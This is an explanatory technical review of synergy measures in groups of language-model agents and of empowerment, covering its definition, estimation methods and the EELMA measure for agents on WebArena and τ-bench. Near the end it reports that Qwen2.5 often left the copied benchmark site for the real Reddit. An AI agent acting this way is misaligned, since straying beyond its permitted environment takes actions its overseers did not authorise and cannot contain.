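Only 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the practical criterion at the 5 percent level, fewer than expected by chance, but combining the p-values of all 600 groups gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen when many groups lean slightly in the same direction, so the result is evidence of an average tendency and does not show that any particular group is synergistic. On the test for emergence capacity, 37 percent of plain groups passed, as did 44 percent of persona groups and 18 percent of groups whose members were told to think about the others.

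The table gives p-values for tests of whether scores exceed zero after subtracting the median of the shuffled records. Small values are evidence of a positive score. The two middle rows are for guesses sorted into three bins instead of two.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, trend removed | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Emergence capacity, trend removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
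| Emergence capacity, halving program subtracted | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Information from three agents about the next error, trend removed | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The two rows for emergence capacity contradict each other. With one baseline, every condition shows synergy except the one that asks agents to think about the others, while with the other baseline only that condition does. Riedl prefers the halving program as the baseline because it is closer to what agents without coordination would do in this game. That is a good reason, but a p-value of 0.025 from one of many analyses is modest support for the claim that the instruction creates complementary roles.

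The result in the last row is much clearer. The instruction made the group's next error predictable from its members' current guesses, which Riedl describes as a move from a chaotic state to a stable one. But the guesses of three agents gave no more information about that error than those of the best pair among them, so the gain came from agents lining up with the group's feedback and not from combinations of three. Agents also differed more consistently in how high they guessed when they had personas, and more still when they also thought about the others. Which personas were in a group made no detectable difference.

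Synergy and redundancy predicted success together (p = 0.014) but not separately, and each increased the other's benefit by about 27 percent. This may be because the game requires both. With a target of 83, for example, all the agents have to settle near 8, which makes their guesses redundant, but a few have to guess 9, which requires them to complement one another.

The data behind this account of teamwork are thin. Successful groups stop early, so Riedl calculated both quantities from the first ten rounds to make groups comparable. Ten rounds give nine transitions between rounds, spread over 16 possible combinations of two agents' current and next guesses. About 23 percent of groups had finished by then, and the analysis compensates by giving extra weight to similar groups. The experiment also randomised the prompts but not the synergy. In a test of whether the instruction improved results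 through synergy, the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

Results from four other models, with 100 groups per condition, do not show that thinking about the others beats having a persona:

| Success rate | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
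| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, often got stuck. When 8 was too low and 9 too high, it kept rereading the instructions because it could not work out what the other agents were doing. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they noticed they were reconsidering more than once.

### Synergy as a condition for emergence

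Riedl and Rosas propose that behaviour should count as emergent only if the parts of the system carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. People often call a team of AI agents more than the sum of its parts when it outperforms a single agent, which Riedl and Rosas consider too loose. Researchers use "synergy" for gains from teamwork, for interactions inside a neural network and for the benefits of working with an AI assistant, and nobody can compare these claims without a common definition.

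The paper also describes a stricter criterion than the two from the guessing game: a property of the whole group must provide unique information about the system's future, which no individual member provides. This criterion is closest to the theory, but it requires the statistics of the entire system, so it is rarely practical.

When a full decomposition isn't feasible, Riedl and Rosas suggest identifying synergy by ruling out the other parts one by one. Their example is a study in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI assistant. People improved even on questions that the assistant could not solve alone, so Riedl and Rosas conclude that the improvement did not come from the assistant's unique information. On the hardest questions, people alone also knew almost nothing, which rules out redundancy. They attribute the remaining improvement to synergy.

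The weak step is the one about the assistant, because an assistant that gets the final answer wrong may still supply the right formula or rule out an option, and that is information about the correct answer. The definition of synergy also includes cases where the assistant prompts someone to remember a fact they already knew, because the fact appears in neither party's separate answers. Few people would call that a new capability of the pair.

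Riedl and Rosas agree that researchers should keep using simpler measures such as mutual information, which need less data, but point out that these measures mix synergy with redundancy. They also accept the O-information, which is easier to calculate, as a summary, as long as the claim itself distinguishes synergy from redundancy. Some critics say that neural networks, groups of agents and human-AI pairs have too little in common for one framework. Riedl and Rosas reply that testing the framework's predictions will settle this. One prediction is that people who are good at judging what others think will activate the more synergistic parts of a language model when they write to it.

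A harder problem is that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the time step or the redundancy function. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge this and ask researchers to justify these choices theoretically and test whether the results are robust to them. In the guessing game, however, two reasonable baselines gave opposite answers. A positive estimate of synergy is not enough to establish emergence, though synergy may be a sensible requirement for claiming it. A positive estimate also doesn't show that the team performs better. In the GPT-4.1 groups, the prompts changed the coordination statistics without significantly changing the success rate.

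Interventions would give firmer evidence. Riedl and Rosas describe work on single language models in which disabling the components that ranked highest for synergy reduced performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did. The guessing game would allow a similar experiment. Agents there affect one another only through the shared feedback, which also influences all of them at once, so dependence between two agents' guesses is weak evidence of what either does to the other. If all ten agents guess 8 and the target sum is 83, raising agent A's guess to 10 leaves the feedback at "too low", while raising it to 12 changes the feedback to "too high" for everyone. Restarting a game many times from the same round, with a different guess for A each time, would measure A's influence on agent B directly.

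## Calculating empowerment

Calculating empowerment requires data on all the actions available to the agent, including those it never takes by itself. Restarting a game from the same point and trying a different move each time also provides this data.

### The loop of acting and sensing

An agent reads its sensors, acts, changes the state of the world and reads its sensors again. Klyubin and colleagues treat the stretch from action to later reading as a communication channel. The source A is the agent's action, the target B is its own later sensor reading, and the channel's capacity is the agent's empowerment:

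empowerment = max over p(â) of I(A;B)

The hat again marks an intervention. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) disconnect the agent's actions from its sensors and draw them from an independent random source. They compare this to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" of the agent's body. Without this step, a robot that switches on its headlights only at dusk would appear to make the sky darker.

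An agent's effective empowerment is the mutual information under the policy it follows. If the agent always takes the same action, its effective empowerment is 0 bits, however high its empowerment. An agent that seeks empowerment uses the maximising action probabilities only to calculate the empowerment of each state, as Salge and colleagues explain. It then moves towards states with higher empowerment, rather than picking its actions at random from those probabilities.

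A single action often changes little, so most calculations use sequences of n actions. If r is the state in which the agent starts and Bₙ is the reading after the last action, the n-step empowerment of that state is

E(r) = max over p(â₁,…,âₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ; Bₙ | r)

Weighting E(r) by how often each state occurs gives the agent's average empowerment.

### Counting reachable states

If a given sequence of actions always leads to the same reading, knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about B, and the mutual information equals H(B). This entropy is highest when all the readings that the agent can bring about are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of those readings.

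Klyubin and colleagues start with an agent on an infinite grid of square cells. It can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, and its sensor shows its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 61 for five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five actions, but many end in the same cell. For example, moving north and then south has the same result as staying put twice.

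Walls reduce the number of cells within reach. In a 10-by-10 maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells).

### Noisy outcomes

Counting the possible sensor readings overstates an agent's control when the same action can lead to different readings. Suppose an agent has two actions and its sensor either shows a signal or doesn't. One action never produces the signal, and the other produces it half the time. Two readings are possible, but the agent has much less than 1 bit of empowerment because it can't reliably produce the signal.

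The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity by adjusting the probabilities of the actions step by step:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Calculate the overall probability p(b) of each reading.
3. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ p(b|â) log₂ [p(b|â) / p(b)], the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the readings after that action and the readings overall.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

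With natural logarithms, step 4 uses e instead of 2. The steps shift probability from actions whose results resemble the overall mix to actions with distinctive results. The starting probabilities don't have to be equal, but none can be 0, because 0 stays 0 when multiplied.

If the agent uses the two actions equally often, the signal appears in a quarter of trials. The silent action always leads to no signal, which has an overall probability of 0.75, so its divergence is log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. The noisy action's divergence is 0.5 × log₂ (0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂ (0.5/0.75) = 0.208 bits. The mutual information under equal use is the average of the two, 0.311 bits.

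Step 4 turns the probabilities into 0.5 × 1.333 = 0.667 and 0.5 × 1.155 = 0.577. After rescaling, they are 0.536 and 0.464.

| Updates | Probability of silent action | d, silent action | d, noisy action | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
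| Limit | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The best mix uses the silent action 60 percent of the time and gives 0.322 bits, only slightly more than using each action equally often. The silent action has the larger share because its result is certain.

Salge and colleagues stop the algorithm when the estimate hardly changes from one update to the next. A safer test uses the divergences, since the capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the largest d. After three updates, the capacity is between 0.321 and 0.345 bits.

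Estimating the channel's probabilities from trials requires several trials of each action. Suppose a machine has three buttons and lights up red, green or blue at random, whichever button the agent presses. The agent's empowerment is 0. But if the agent presses each button only once, there is a 22 percent chance of seeing three different colours, and the calculation would then give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Shuffling the recorded outcomes among the actions and recalculating shows how much apparent control arises by chance.

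### The same box, seen and unseen

Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense as well as on what it can do. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid and calculated five-step empowerment in four versions:

| | Box can't move | Agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor shows only the agent's position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Sensor also shows the box's position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

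An agent next to a fixed box can't enter the box's cell or reach two of the cells behind it in five steps, which leaves 58 reachable cells, or 5.86 bits of empowerment. Seeing the box doesn't change this value because the box never moves.

If the agent can push the box and see it, each outcome is a combination of the agent's position and the box's position. Two paths to the same cell count separately if they leave the box in different places. Next to the box, the agent can reach about 220 combinations, so empowerment is highest where it was lowest with the fixed box. An agent that can push the box but can't see it has the same empowerment as on an empty grid.

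The researcher therefore has to decide what counts as sensing an outcome. In a companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does if the sensor includes the feeling of the hands, but not if it registers only the open page. They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, so empowerment can miss effects that matter a great deal to others.

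### How far ahead to look

With a horizon of one step, only adjacent walls affect empowerment. In the maze, it ranges from 1 bit, where the agent can reach two cells, to 2.32 bits, where it can reach five. An agent in a small room may have as much empowerment as one in an open field. With a longer horizon, empowerment depends on more of the surroundings, but still not on anything beyond the horizon. On the grid with the box, every cell more than five steps from the box has the same five-step empowerment.

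A longer horizon can also compensate for noise. Suppose the signal from the earlier example stays on once it appears. An agent with two steps can use the noisy action twice and produce the signal with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5. This raises its empowerment from 0.322 to 0.558 bits.

If the horizon is too long, however, all states have the same empowerment, so an agent can't use it to choose between them. The maze has 100 connected cells, so no two are more than 99 moves apart. With 99 steps, the agent can reach every cell from any other, and its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere.

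A sensor that is too detailed has the same effect. If the agent could sense every action it took, all 3,125 five-step sequences would count as different outcomes, and its empowerment would be 11.61 bits in every cell, however confined. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-knowing and all-powerful agents find no state better than another. They leave open how to choose the right limits. A sensible precaution is to repeat the calculation for several horizons and report whether the ranking of states changes.

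Long horizons are also expensive. Ten steps on the grid already give almost 10 million sequences, so larger problems require approximations.

### What the agent knows about its state

State-dependent empowerment assumes that the agent knows its state. Suppose the sensor reads 1 when the agent's action differs from C's coin and 0 when they match. If the agent knows how the coin landed, it can produce either reading and has 1 bit of empowerment. If it doesn't know, both readings are equally likely whichever action it takes, so it has 0 bits. If it has a clue about the coin that is right 90 percent of the time, it has 0.531 bits, the capacity of a binary symmetric channel with a 10 percent error rate.

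Klyubin and colleagues show that such knowledge never lowers average empowerment. They propose judging which features of the world an agent should track by how much knowing them raises that average. Another agent whose moves affect the sensor has the same effect as C's coin, so empowerment also depends on how predictable other agents are.

An agent can calculate its own empowerment only from its beliefs. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the result subjective empowerment, which approaches the objective value as the beliefs become more accurate. It also proposes a "true" empowerment, which covers only what the agent can do given its objective or preferences. This is closer to what people often mean by an agent's abilities. But the more an objective restricts the agent's choices, the closer this measure comes to describing what the agent does rather than what it could do.

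### Reacting along the way

The n-step formula is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) notes that the agent must therefore be able to produce and carry out n actions from every state. A closed-loop agent can look at each reading before choosing the next action.

For example, suppose an agent acts twice. Its first reading shows C's coin, and its second shows whether its second action differed from the coin. If the agent fixes both actions in advance, it can't control the second reading, so its open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. If it chooses its second action after seeing the first reading, it can produce whichever second reading it wants.

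Philippe Capdepuy's closed-loop definition replaces mutual information with directed information, as Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe:

I(A₁,…,Aₙ → B₁,…,Bₙ) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aᵢ; Bᵢ | B₁,…,Bᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions so far help predict the current reading once the earlier readings are known, much as transfer entropy does. The maximum is over all policies, including those that react to earlier readings. In the example, this maximum is 1 bit.

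The two definitions differ in which readings they use, as well as in feedback. The open-loop formula uses only the final reading, while Capdepuy's uses every reading along the way. On the open grid, the agent can reach 13 cells in two steps, so its open-loop empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. It can take 25 different paths, so Capdepuy's formula gives log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. The increase doesn't come from feedback, which is useless in a deterministic world. Measuring the benefit of feedback alone requires using the same readings in both calculations.

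Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most settings. This is plausible for mazes, but less so when an agent interacts with others, because it can often observe their moves before choosing its own.

Abel and colleagues also define the reverse of empowerment, plasticity, as the most that an agent's observations can influence its actions. The directed information from actions to observations and the directed information from observations to actions add up to the mutual information between the two sequences. Abel and colleagues use a general form of this rule to prove that empowerment and plasticity can conflict, so an agent may have to give up some control to remain responsive.

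### Three hypotheses

Salge and colleagues state three hypotheses behind research on empowerment, and say that the work so far does not settle any of them:

- The behavioural hypothesis: evolution has produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment.
- The evolutionary hypothesis: adaptation through evolution increases the empowerment of organisms.
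- The AI hypothesis: empowerment gives artificial agents a motivation that needs no particular task and leads to behaviour useful for many goals.

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of the behavioural hypothesis. It analysed data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, who start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover up to 720 others. The researchers scored each element by the number of new elements it leads to. For example, "human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. Since players don't know these numbers in advance, the main analysis used neural networks to approximate what people might expect from each combination.

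Players preferred combinations with high scores, with a regression coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for elements they had rarely used. They were also more likely to continue playing after creating elements with many uses. The preference for high scores disappeared among 98 people who played a smaller version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names, but was clear among 97 people who played a matching version with ordinary names. People therefore seem to use their knowledge of the world to judge which elements will be useful.

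The score counts future elements, which resembles counting reachable states but is not a channel capacity. A harder problem is that making "human" is also a good plan for a player who only wants a large collection. Brändle and colleagues addressed part of this by comparing only combinations that would both succeed or both fail, and the scores still predicted players' choices, with a coefficient of 0.08. But this rules out only a preference for immediate success. A player who plans several discoveries ahead would make the same choices without valuing options for their own sake.

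Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, separated control from variety. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turn a star into another star. One machine always produced the same size, another produced a size that matched the slot, and the third produced a random size. With three slots, the second machine gives its user log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of empowerment. The other two give none, because the choice of slot doesn't affect the size of the star they produce.

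When asked which machine they would keep for work, 75 percent of adults and 49 percent of children chose the second. For play, 59 percent of adults still chose it, but the children's choices were spread evenly across the machines. The behavioural hypothesis is about situations without a specific goal, such as play, so the children's result counts against it. Evidence from infants is more favourable. Yiu and colleagues describe earlier studies in which infants smiled and cooed when their own movements caused an effect, but not when it happened independently of them.

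*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) found that people with higher empowerment achieved more while exploring, as did people who visited a greater variety of states. These correlations do not show which of the two, if either, people were seeking.

Klyubin and colleagues simulated the evolution of sensors in an agent that moves around a signal source. Each sensor was a set of detectors around the agent, and the sensors that gave the highest four-step empowerment survived. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters that registered the agent's position relative to it. From 12 cells on, they were arcs that registered only the source's direction. Selection for empowerment can therefore produce sensible sensors without anyone specifying what they should measure. But the evolutionary hypothesis is about selection for survival and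 reproduction. A more relevant test, suggested by Salge and colleagues, is to evolve agents for other objectives and check whether their empowerment rises.

The AI hypothesis has the clearest demonstration. Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a hinged pole, which an agent can push left or right. They calculated ten-step empowerment with the pole's angle as the sensor reading. Beyond a critical angle, the pole falls whatever the agent does, so empowerment is 0. A controller that always chose the push leading to the highest empowerment kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that goal. However, the choice of sensor defined part of the task, because empowerment would have depended much less on the pole if the agent had sensed only the cart's position.

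In the maze, cells with high empowerment tend to be close, on average, to all the others, so they are good places to wait when the destination is not yet known. Salge and colleagues report that this relationship can fail when something important lies beyond the horizon. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) found a similar limit in a simulated agent that looked five steps ahead. The agent reached a food source and then explored only the area nearby.

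Language models provide weaker evidence. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, gave four models from 2024 up to 500 attempts at *Little Alchemy 2*. OpenAI's o1 discovered 177 elements on average, compared with 42 for people, and its choices followed the empowerment scores more closely than people's did. The other three models discovered between 9 and 35 elements, and their choices barely followed the scores. But a model that is better at guessing which elements combine would both choose high-scoring elements and discover more, whether or not it was seeking empowerment.

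### Goals in states with few options

Salge and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to the AI hypothesis, which is that an agent that maximises empowerment won't go to a goal state with low empowerment. In the maze, such an agent heads for a cell from which it can reach 46 cells in five steps, counting the starting cell. If its task is to wait in the cell from which it can reach only 11, maximising empowerment works against the task. Extending the horizon doesn't solve this, because with 99 steps the agent is indifferent between the two cells.

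Changing the sensors sometimes helps. If the confined cell contained a parcel that the agent could move and see, the agent's empowerment there would rise, as it does next to the pushable box. But delivering the parcel may mean handing it over for good, and then the agent can no longer move it. Many worthwhile goals use up options in this way, just as buying a house uses up money that could have been spent on something else.

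Klyubin and colleagues claim only that an agent should keep its options open when all else is equal. That suits an agent that has no task yet or has to choose between equally good routes to its goal. Otherwise, the agent needs a separate objective, and the designer has to decide how much of that objective to give up to keep options open.

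## Estimating empowerment in large environments

Calculating empowerment exactly means following every action sequence to its results. With five available actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and more than 30 billion of fifteen. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm also has to go through every possible sensor reading, which is infeasible if the sensor is a camera. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give black-and-white images as an example. Even a 20-by-20-pixel image has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with 121 digits.

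Continuous readings, such as the angle of a joint, turn the sum over readings into an integral, which usually has no exact solution. Without noise, two actions count as having different outcomes even if their results differ only slightly, so almost every state has the same maximal empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) therefore adds a little random noise to deterministic simulations to represent the limited precision of motors or sensors. The amount of noise affects the resulting empowerment value.

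Sorting the readings into bins avoids the integral but can create false differences between states. Suppose an agent on a line can move 0.2 to the left or right, and the analyst rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, the two moves lead to 1.3 and 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so the agent appears to have 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0, both new positions round to 1, so it appears to have none.

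### Keeping only the most useful sequences

One way to look further ahead, called impoverished empowerment, is to discard most action sequences early. It starts with all sequences of a few steps and keeps those that contribute most to the agent's empowerment. It then extends each by another few steps and selects again. If we keep 20 of the 3,125 five-step sequences and extend each in every possible way, we examine 65,625 sequences to look ten steps ahead, instead of almost 10 million.

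In a deterministic world, the method keeps at most one sequence for each end state. A little noise helps because it makes neighbouring end states overlap, so the method favours sequences whose end states are further apart. Using fewer sequences cannot increase the capacity, so the result is a lower bound. This bound can be far too low if a discarded sequence ends at the entrance to a large room, because the first few steps give no information about what lies beyond it.

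### Gaussian approximations

Jung and colleagues keep the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm but estimate the integral from random samples. They assume that the readings after each action sequence follow a Gaussian distribution. For each sequence, they draw sample readings and average log₂ [p(b|â) / p(b)] over them, which approximates the divergence that the algorithm needs. Each sampled reading's probability must be evaluated under every sequence, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of sequences. With 3,125 sequences and 100 samples each, one update takes almost a billion evaluations. Jung and colleagues typically look only three or five steps ahead.

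Their method also works when the agent doesn't know the rules of its environment. The agent learns them from experience with Gaussian process regression, which predicts both a value and its uncertainty. To predict several steps ahead, the method feeds each average prediction into the next one and ignores the accumulated uncertainty. This makes outcomes look less noisy than they are, which tends to overstate empowerment. Jung and colleagues consider the error negligible over such short horizons.

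A faster approximation assumes that the effect of an action is roughly linear. If the reading is g times the action plus Gaussian noise of variance N, and the variance of the actions cannot exceed P, then

empowerment = ½ log₂ (1 + g²P/N)

With g = 1, P = 3 and N = 1, the formula gives 1 bit. In a state where the motor has half the effect, it gives 0.404 bits. For several motors and sensors, a standard matrix decomposition splits the system into separate channels of this kind. The formula requires a limit on the size of the actions, because otherwise the agent could drown out the noise with larger movements. It is unreliable where a slightly stronger push has a completely different effect, such as tipping a balanced pole past the point of recovery.

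### A variational lower bound

Mohamed and Rezende avoid modelling the sensor readings by working backwards from the outcome to the action. Mutual information is symmetric, so for a given starting state we can write it as

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

The first term is easy to calculate, because the agent chooses its own action probabilities. The second requires p(a|b), the probability that the agent took action a if the later reading is b, which we usually don't know. We can replace it with a guess q(a|b), such as the output of a neural network trained to infer the action from the result. The average surprise under the guess exceeds the true conditional entropy by a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

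−Σ p(a,b) log₂ q(a|b) = H(A|B) + Σ p(b) D(p(a|b)‖q(a|b))

A divergence is never negative, so

I(A;B) ≥ H(A) + Σ p(a,b) log₂ q(a|b)

The right-hand side is the variational lower bound, which Mohamed and Rezende took from earlier work by Barber and Agakov. It equals the mutual information when the guess is perfect. We can estimate the bound from recorded actions and results without knowing the transition probabilities. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any action probabilities can reach, so the bound is also a lower bound on empowerment.

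A loose bound still ranks states correctly if it is equally loose in all of them, but otherwise it can reverse their order. Suppose that in one state, four equally likely actions lead to four different readings, so the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. The readings look similar, and the network gives the correct action a probability of only 0.4. The bound is then 2 + log₂ 0.4 = 0.678 bits. In another state, two equally likely actions lead to two different readings, and the network gives the correct action a probability of 0.95, so the bound is 1 + log₂ 0.95 = 0.926 bits. An agent guided by these estimates would choose the second state, although its empowerment is half as high. The network learns from experience, so the bound is probably loosest in states the agent has rarely visited, which could bias the agent toward familiar states.

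Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving the guesses and adjusting the action probabilities. The computation their action networks need grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. They compared their estimates with exact values in grid worlds of up to 400 states, using images as input and a horizon of five steps. The maps of high and low empowerment matched, and in a world with two rooms the correlation was 1.00, with an R² of 0.90. The lower R² probably means that the estimates were off by a consistent amount, which doesn't change the order of the states.

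In larger environments, the only available check was whether the agent's behaviour made sense. One agent was drawn to a key and, once it held the key, to the door that the key opened. Another learned to keep away from a predator. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects that these experiments relied on planning, which requires a model of what each action will do. The bound can be estimated from samples alone, but an agent that compares the empowerment of its possible next states has to predict those states.

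*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes that empowerment is difficult to estimate even when the rules of the environment are known, because mutual information between high-dimensional variables is hard to estimate. It proposes learning a compact representation of the images first.

### Contrastive estimates

A contrastive estimator learns to recognise the actual result of an action among decoys. A network gives a score f to each pair of an action and a later state, and training raises the score of real pairs relative to mismatched ones. With K candidates, including the real one, the estimate is the average of

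log₂ [e^f(real pair) / average of e^f over the K candidates]

This is also a lower bound on mutual information. The ratio is at most K, which it approaches when the real pair's score is much higher than the others, so the bound can never exceed log₂ K. The limit is 2 bits with four candidates and 8 bits with 256. Even with 256 candidates, states with 9 and 12 bits of empowerment could therefore look the same.

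### What the agent does and what it could do

Variational and contrastive methods are simpler if they use the agent's own action probabilities instead of searching for the best ones. They then estimate effective empowerment instead of capacity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this quantity "on-policy empowerment".

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) shows that effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about the agent's next action, so it is 0 bits wherever the agent always does the same thing.

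Mutual information can be well below empowerment even when an agent uses all its actions equally often. In an example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. With equally likely actions, the mutual information is 0.081 bits, but empowerment is 1 bit because the agent can choose between two outcomes. In another example, two actions lead to different states, but most longer sequences end in a trap. With equally likely sequences, the mutual information falls from 1 bit at one step to 0.19 bits at five, while empowerment stays at 1 bit.

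### Measuring language-model agents from their transcripts

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) proposes effective empowerment as a measure of an agent's general capability. Its method, EELMA, uses transcripts in which the agent reads a text description of its situation and replies with an action.

1. Choose a step in a transcript and a later step from the same transcript, with short gaps more likely than long ones.
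2. Use a pretrained text encoder and an additional layer to turn the observation, the action and the later observation into lists of 32 numbers.
3. Train a contrastive estimator to match the current observation with the later one, and another to match the observation and action together with the later one.
4. Subtract the first score from the second and average the difference over many examples.

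The difference approximates the local value log₂ [p(later state|state, action) / p(later state|state)]. Its average is a conditional mutual information, similar to transfer entropy but with the current state replacing the target's past. The source is a single action, and the agent's own policy chooses all the actions after it.

Each contrastive score comes from a lower bound, but the difference between two scores can be too high or too low. Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two text games in which they could estimate effective empowerment directly by counting: a grid where an agent moves around boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. EELMA ranked states much as counting did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. In one comparison of averages, EELMA gave 0.149 bits for the grid and counting gave 0.134, while for the puzzle EELMA gave 0.223 bits and counting gave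 0.295.

EELMA's advantage over counting should be greatest when the same situation is described in different words. Song and colleagues had a language model reword the observations. EELMA's root mean square error was then 0.048 bits for the grid and 0.127 for the puzzle, compared with 0.302 and 0.438 for counting. However, their appendix reports that EELMA's average estimate for the reworded puzzle fell to 0.025 bits, 0.270 below the true value. The two puzzle results are inconsistent, because an average error can't exceed the root mean square error over the same states with the same weights. Only the grid result is therefore good evidence that EELMA's estimates stay accurate after rewording.

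The choice of encoder determines which texts count as different states, much as the choice of sensor determines which positions count as different in a maze. An encoder with 22 million parameters gave smaller errors on the reworded grid than one with 110 million. Retraining all of an encoder's weights made training collapse, but adding a small set of adjustable weights worked.

### Prompting, memory and model size

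Song and colleagues then varied the agents. Without an instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. Giving agents their responses from the last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the puzzle. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 had higher values, but size had no clear effect for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. Across these variations, effective empowerment was strongly correlated with discounted reward, which gives less credit for successes that take more steps.

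Illegal moves may explain part of this correlation. An illegal move in either game leaves everything where it was, so it earns no reward and has little effect on later states. Agents that make fewer illegal moves would score higher on both measures, even if they planned no better.

In harder versions of the games, with more boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to the channel capacity. Comparing the two is more informative than effective empowerment alone, because it separates the influence possible in the environment from the influence the agent achieves.

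### Web browsing and customer service

Song and colleagues ran a more realistic test on WebArena, a benchmark with copies of working websites. The table shows their results for three OpenAI models, all released in 2025 or earlier.

| Site | Model | Effective empowerment (bits) | Tasks solved | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 0.508 | 14.4% | 0.063 |
| GitLab | o3 | 0.383 | 12.2% | 0.035 |
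| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 0.417 | 11.1% | 0.032 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 0.710 | 14.2% | 0.054 |
| Reddit | o3 | 0.387 | 17.1% | 0.032 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 0.421 | 4.7% | 0.015 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 0.688 | 12.8% | 0.066 |
| Shopping | o3 | 0.553 | 15.0% | 0.059 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 0.496 | 15.5% | 0.070 |
| Shopping administration | GPT-4o | 0.455 | 14.8% | 0.069 |
| Shopping administration | o3 | 0.362 | 17.0% | 0.060 |
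| Shopping administration | GPT-4o-mini | 0.356 | 9.3% | 0.046 |

GPT-4o had the highest effective empowerment on every site and the highest discounted reward on three, but GitLab was the only site where it solved the most tasks. On Reddit, o3 solved more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini but had slightly lower effective empowerment. The measure therefore seems to depend more on how quickly these agents succeeded than on how often they did.

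Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between estimated empowerment and discounted reward on three of the sites. They found no clear relationship on the shopping site, where they suspect that reasoning about prices was the bottleneck. Over all 16 combinations of site and model, including Qwen2.5, the correlation was only 0.39. That is higher than the maximum of 0.16 for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited, but a rank correlation over 16 independent points must reach about 0.50 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

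Some agents had high values for reasons unrelated to how well they did their tasks. In about 41 percent of its Reddit transcripts, Qwen2.5 left the copied site for outside pages, mostly on the real Reddit. This gave it many different later states but didn't help with its tasks. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, effective empowerment rose with model size on airline tasks, from 0.59 to 0.74 bits. It fell with model size on retail tasks, where all the models failed at least 93 percent of the time. The smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which EELMA counted as effects of their actions.

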